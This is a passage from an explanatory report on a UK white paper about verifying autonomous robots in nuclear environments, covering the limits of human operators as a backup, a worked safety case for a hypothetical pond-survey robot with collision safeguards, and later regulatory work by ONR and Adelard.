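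Adelard takes a similar view of full autonomy. Without major advances in assurance, it expects fully autonomous systems to be limited to uses where every possible behaviour is demonstrably safe. But for AI in general, Adelard allows an operator to argue that a remaining hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because the AI prevents a greater one. The proximity rule does not allow that argument. It could exclude a robot that helps a worker with a dangerous job but poses a small risk itself, leaving the worker to do the job unaided.

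The rule also fits awkwardly with the white paper's model for V&V, in which a robot handed table legs to people. It makes more sense as a requirement to rely on physical limits where possible and otherwise keep people away. If that was the intent, "adequately safe", which the paper uses elsewhere, would have been clearer.

### When the operator is the backup

A human backup works only if the operator notices a problem and can bring the system to a safe state in time. Putting a person "in the loop" does not guarantee either step. Adelard compares the operator to the safety driver in an autonomous car, who must recognise unsafe driving early enough to prevent a crash.

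People may rely too heavily on the AI because they overestimate what it can do, or because they keep trusting it after conditions have changed and its performance has declined. This can greatly reduce safety. Suppose that software makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 100 tasks and the operator catches 9 out of 10 of these errors. One task in 1,000 then goes wrong. If the operator comes to trust the software more and catches only half of the errors, the rate rises to 1 in 200, five times as high, although the software is no worse. Operators can also trust the system too little and learn to ignore it after frequent false alarms.

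Operators may also lose the skills they need to take over. Adelard warns of a gradual loss of safety skills across the nuclear sector, and says that people who supervise AI need, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves. The problem is older than modern AI. The 2021 study for ONR cites research on the "ironies of automation", in which operators get less practice and so cope less well with the difficult situations that automation leaves to them.

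Operators can miss the same plausible but wrong answers that monitors miss, so Adelard concludes that a safety argument cannot assume a person will intervene. Adelard's warnings are expert judgements rather than measurements from nuclear sites, but they identify a real weakness in relying on a human backup.

Several of the white paper's principles help with parts of this problem. A clear range of permitted behaviour makes departures easier to spot, though it doesn't help anyone spot a wrong answer within that range. Physical barriers and automatic fallbacks reduce the need for someone to notice a failure in time. Competence tests can show that an operator can take over, but the white paper doesn't recommend that developers repeat them as skills fade.

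None of the 42 principles requires operators to keep practising the tasks that a robot has taken over. Regular remote-control sessions would maintain their skills and test the backup link. Sites would lose some of the time that automation saves, and operators would still need separate training for rare emergencies.

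## From principles to a safety case, and how the paper was received

The RAIN Hub white paper describes the evidence developers should produce but gives almost no advice on assembling it into a safety case. It mentions safety cases only in a passage about neural-network classifiers. A developer who followed all 42 principles would have proofs, simulations and test results, but would still have to work out what they showed, taken together, about the system's safety.

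### The Culham workshop

RAIN held a workshop on this problem at Culham Science Centre on 16 March 2022. The safety cases for its own robots provided little precedent. RAIN (2022) described the one for Vega, a robot it had deployed at the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland, as relatively simple because the only significant hazard was that the robot might become contaminated. An operator controlled Vega remotely, so its safety case did not need to address autonomy.

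Luckcuck summarised the white paper for the workshop. Chris Anderson of the University of Manchester then presented a safety case for a hypothetical autonomous robot. In his slides, *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments* (2022), Anderson blamed the lack of such cases largely on how few people understood the technology and knew how to construct one.

Anderson put the example online that May as *Safety Case Framework for Autonomous Robotics for Nuclear* (2022). Anderson and Louise Dennis, a co-author of the white paper, wrote it up in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023), where they state that their approach builds on the white paper. ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on the example. Their comments are useful but amount to much less than a formal assessment, which would need a real robot and a real site.

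### A robot on a storage pond

The hypothetical robot floats on a pond more than 10 metres deep that stores spent fuel at a nuclear site. It maps the contents with sonar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a camera, and a machine-learning classifier interprets the pictures. Workers clearing the pond could then go straight to the most important spots and spend less time beside the water.

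The safety case's main claim is that the robot is adequately safe for this task in this pond. Anderson first justifies using a robot at all, in *Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe*. A camera hung from a crane could not do the survey alone because of sediment in the water. But the robot could hit the side of the pond, splash contaminated water up to a metre beyond the edge, or become radioactive waste if it failed. Anderson replies that a crane's gripper could do similar damage, and would spend longer in the pond if nobody had mapped the fuel. Parts of this argument are still blank because only a real project could supply the measurements.

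The example focuses on collision. A hard collision might damage the pond lining and release water from the top 5 centimetres. Anderson and Dennis estimate that a worker would then receive a dose below 2 millisieverts (mSv). Anderson's slides give 0.01 mSv for a 100-gram bag of Brazil nuts, so 2 mSv is equivalent to about 200 bags. Anderson and Dennis based their dose estimate on general experience of such ponds, but a real operator would use its own site's records.

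Collision may not need a safeguard. Anderson suggested calculating the robot's maximum kinetic energy and showing that a collision at that energy could not damage the pond. For example, a 40-kilogram robot moving at 0.25 metres per second has 1.25 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 1-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 13 centimetres. Vega's safety case also treated collision as needing no mitigation. Anderson and Dennis argue more generally that autonomy alone is no reason to add safeguards. For demonstration, they assume that the hazard analysis has called for a safeguard, and offer two designs.

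### Two ways to prevent a collision

Method 1 is a ring of flexible whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The ring works the same way however the robot chooses its route, so people can rely on it without proving anything about the AI. Engineers already know how to test switches and relays and estimate how often they fail. For these reasons, Anderson and Dennis were "reasonably certain" that operators could use Method 1 at once.

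Its weakness is that it can only stop the robot, not steer it around an obstacle or back it away. The robot must also navigate well enough that it rarely touches anything, because frequent contact would wear out the switches and might tempt an operator to disable them.

Anderson recommended a simple guard for off-the-shelf robots too. ONR expects evidence that the developer controlled the whole development process and separate evidence from independent checks of the finished software. A buyer can rarely get either for a commercial robot, and a good record elsewhere is generally not enough.

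Method 2 lets the robot avoid the obstacle:

1. The image classifier looks for obstacles, and an independent ultrasonic or lidar sensor does the same.
2. If either detects one, the system raises an alarm. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting.
3. A rule-based program chooses an evasive action, such as turning or reversing.
4. Conventional control software drives the propellers.
5. If the robot has not avoided the obstacle in time, a timer or runtime monitor triggers a safe action, such as cutting the power.

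Anderson and Dennis thought it infeasible to make a safety claim for a machine-learning classifier, so they designed the system not to need one. The classifier can raise an alarm but cannot cancel one from the other sensor. If the classifier misses a wall, the other sensor should still detect it, and if the classifier mistakes a shadow for a wall, the robot makes an unnecessary turn. The safety case therefore counts only the other sensor's reliability, not any additional help from the classifier.

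The rule-based program can be model checked, as the white paper prefers, but it is also the only decision-maker. In *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.4.1*, a lower branch of the safety case, Anderson acknowledges that the design relies on formal verification instead of a second, different decision-maker. The runtime monitors use the same sensors as the program, so they might not notice a wall that both sensors missed.

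Method 2 also lacked suitable tools. Anderson and Dennis proposed MCAPL, a set of tools that checks the program's actual code, but it was academic software that depended on the Java programming language. They wanted a language and operating system designed for safety-critical work. They also knew of no tool that could check timing requirements in the code itself, such as whether a decision to turn comes early enough to avoid a collision. UPPAAL could check timing, but only in a model of the program.

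They expected suitable tools in the medium term. In March 2026 Adelard said that techniques for explaining and verifying AI in safety-critical roles were still immature, though it was assessing AI in general rather than tools for rule-based programs.

### What the numbers can support

The white paper sets no numerical targets, so Anderson had to supply some. The example assumes up to two dangerous failures a year for each of two hazards, collision and splashing, or four in all. Multiplying that total by the chance that the safeguard fails gives the expected number of accidents a year.

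| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures a year before the safeguard acts | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that the safeguard fails | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Expected accidents a year | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| Average time between accidents | 2,500 years | About 830 years |

These figures show how the argument works but are not evidence that a real robot would be this safe. Anderson concedes that Method 1's figure would be difficult to reach, even with four switches, any one of which is enough, and parts built to the highest industrial safety rating. A short-range sonar that also cuts the power could help.

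The safety case places both safeguards in Class 3. In ONR's silo example, the lowest chance of failure that could be claimed for a Class 3 safeguard was 1 in 100. With that chance of failure, the pond robot would have an accident about every 25 years. An operator would need either much stronger evidence for the safeguard or an argument that an accident rate that high is tolerable when the dose is so small.

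Method 2's figure is even weaker. Anderson combines the sensor's chance of failing each time it is needed with a yearly failure rate for the decision software, which have different units. The software's rate is also based on the quality of its development process rather than on a count of failures. A proof that the rules meet a requirement does not give the probability that the finished system will fail.

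Anderson also warned that ONR might want Method 1 as well as Method 2, even for a dose below 2 mSv. If a ring of switches is cheap, an operator would struggle to show that adding it was grossly disproportionate. Method 2 would then make the robot more useful without replacing the simpler guard.

Anderson plans for people within 10 metres of the pond to wear waterproof protective clothing, and accepts that a small risk to them remains. The white paper's proximity rule, taken literally, would not allow this.

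### Reception among researchers

In the same month as the workshop, the white paper's three academic authors addressed policymakers in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* (Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck, 2022). They reduced the seven recommendations to three themes: assess ethical hazards, tackle the problems of autonomy across industries, and design systems for verification. They accepted that strong mathematical analysis might be impossible for image classification but considered it essential for high-level decisions, a distinction Method 2 also uses to divide its work.

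Under the heading "Your sector isn't special", they argued that autonomous software raises common problems across sectors. Anderson and Dennis qualify this, adding that an analysis of a robot's behaviour is not enough for a safety case unless it covers the particular task and location. A mine operator could use the white paper's advice on monitors, for example, but not the pond robot's dose estimate.

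The policy article also went beyond the white paper by calling on regulators and policymakers to set minimum standards of transparency and verification in law and enforce them. The white paper's three ONR co-authors did not sign it. A law that prescribed particular techniques would fit poorly with ONR's practice of setting goals, though one that required developers to demonstrate a result would fit better. The academics did not specify what the minimum standards should be.

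In a September 2021 talk on the RAIN hub's progress, Barry Lennox of the University of Manchester called the white paper a "unique collaboration and industry-influencing document" (Lennox, 2021). "Unique collaboration" is plausible, since few regulators work with researchers in this way, but "industry-influencing" was premature because the paper was only twelve weeks old and the judgement came from the hub that had published it.

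Anderson and Dennis went beyond citing the white paper and tried to build a safety case from its approach. Their work is weak evidence of wider uptake, though, because Dennis had co-written the white paper, RAIN's grants funded it, and Anderson's slides thank Andrew White of ONR, presumably the co-author listed as Andy White.

Field trials provide little evidence either. Lennox listed robots at JET and Chernobyl but did not connect them with the white paper. Vega's work at Dounreay could have tested the principles for human-controlled robots, but not those for autonomous ones.

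### Separate work for the regulator

ONR ran its own AI programme while its staff worked with RAIN. In its June 2021 study for ONR, Adelard found the regulator's safety principles sound but thought the guidance beneath them needed interpretation for AI. Adelard also suggested that ONR could "monitor and shape" research at RAIN and elsewhere. ONR staff were already writing the white paper with the hub.

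The two documents agree on much of the engineering. Both recommend simpler monitors around components that are hard to verify. The white paper would allow opaque AI only where necessary, and Adelard reached a similar position from ONR's existing rules. Under those rules, designers should avoid complexity, so an operator would very likely have to explain why a simpler system could not do the job.

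The white paper warns about hidden bias in data. Adelard's study also calls for training data to be accurate and representative, with extra examples of rare events. It warns that test results will look too good if information from the training data leaks into the test data.

The study also addressed how to support a reliability figure when few tests are possible. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an engineer needs about 30,000 successes in a row. At four uses a year, the pond robot would need about 7,500 years to reach that number. Adelard suggested conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with earlier evidence. Engineers might start with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. Many probability distributions fit that belief, so they choose the one that leads to the most pessimistic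 conclusion and then update it with the test results. This guards against optimism in the choice of distribution, but they still need good grounds for the 90% confidence.

In 2023 ONR and CINIF, a nuclear industry research forum, supported a regulatory sandbox, where new technology can be explored with a regulator outside a formal application. According to Adelard, which took part, the participants developed example safety, security and environmental cases to find which parts were hardest to justify.

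One safety case written for ONR's sandbox concerned a robotic glovebox that uses AI to help process nuclear material. Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues built the case with a method called SACE, as they describe in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (2024). The University of York describes SACE as a set of safety case patterns with a process for building safety assurance into development, so it offers the template that the white paper lacks. A team could use the white paper to design the robot and SACE to organise the argument, so choosing SACE did not mean rejecting the white paper.

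In September 2024, ONR and the American and Canadian nuclear regulators published considerations for developing AI. The regulators group systems by how much autonomy they have and how significant a failure would be. The white paper ranks components by their importance to safety, which covers the second factor, but it proposes no scale that combines the two.

### The call for principles in 2026

Adelard's 2021 plan for bringing AI into the nuclear industry allowed one to two years for its first phase, which was to identify gaps and research priorities. In its March 2026 route map, Adelard judged that the industry was still in the early stages of that phase, and added that the pace would depend on how much the industry wanted AI.

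The route map also calls for the UK nuclear industry to agree on a set of AI principles. Adelard complains that many organisations have published principles but said very little about how to apply them. It wants researchers to turn each principle into claims, break those into smaller claims, and identify the evidence for each.

The pond robot shows what this would involve. The white paper's principle is that a verified monitor should keep unpredictable software within safe limits. An operator might turn this into the claim that the robot always stops before it can damage the wall. That claim depends on at least three others: the sensor detects the wall from far enough away, the monitor reacts in time, and the robot stops within the remaining distance. The evidence could be sensor trials in cloudy water, a proof of the monitor's logic with measurements of its reaction time, and stopping tests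 with the heaviest load. The white paper covers much of this engineering, but the developer still has to work out the claims.

The route map's bibliography has 16 entries, including general AI principles from the European Union and the IEEE, but not the white paper. This is a little surprising for a document about nuclear AI principles, since ONR staff co-wrote the white paper. However, the omission does not show that Adelard or ONR rejected it. The route map covers AI throughout nuclear plants, from maintenance forecasts to chatbots, while the white paper concentrates on robots.

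The white paper's authors prefer rule-based agents, but Adelard expects machine learning to be behind most of the AI that the nuclear industry might deploy in the near future. If Adelard is right, the white paper's advice on containing opaque components will apply more often than its advice on avoiding them.

Adelard also raises a problem that the white paper does not cover. Off-the-shelf products will probably contain more and more code written by language models, so even a robot with no AI on board could depend on software that an AI wrote, without its buyer knowing.
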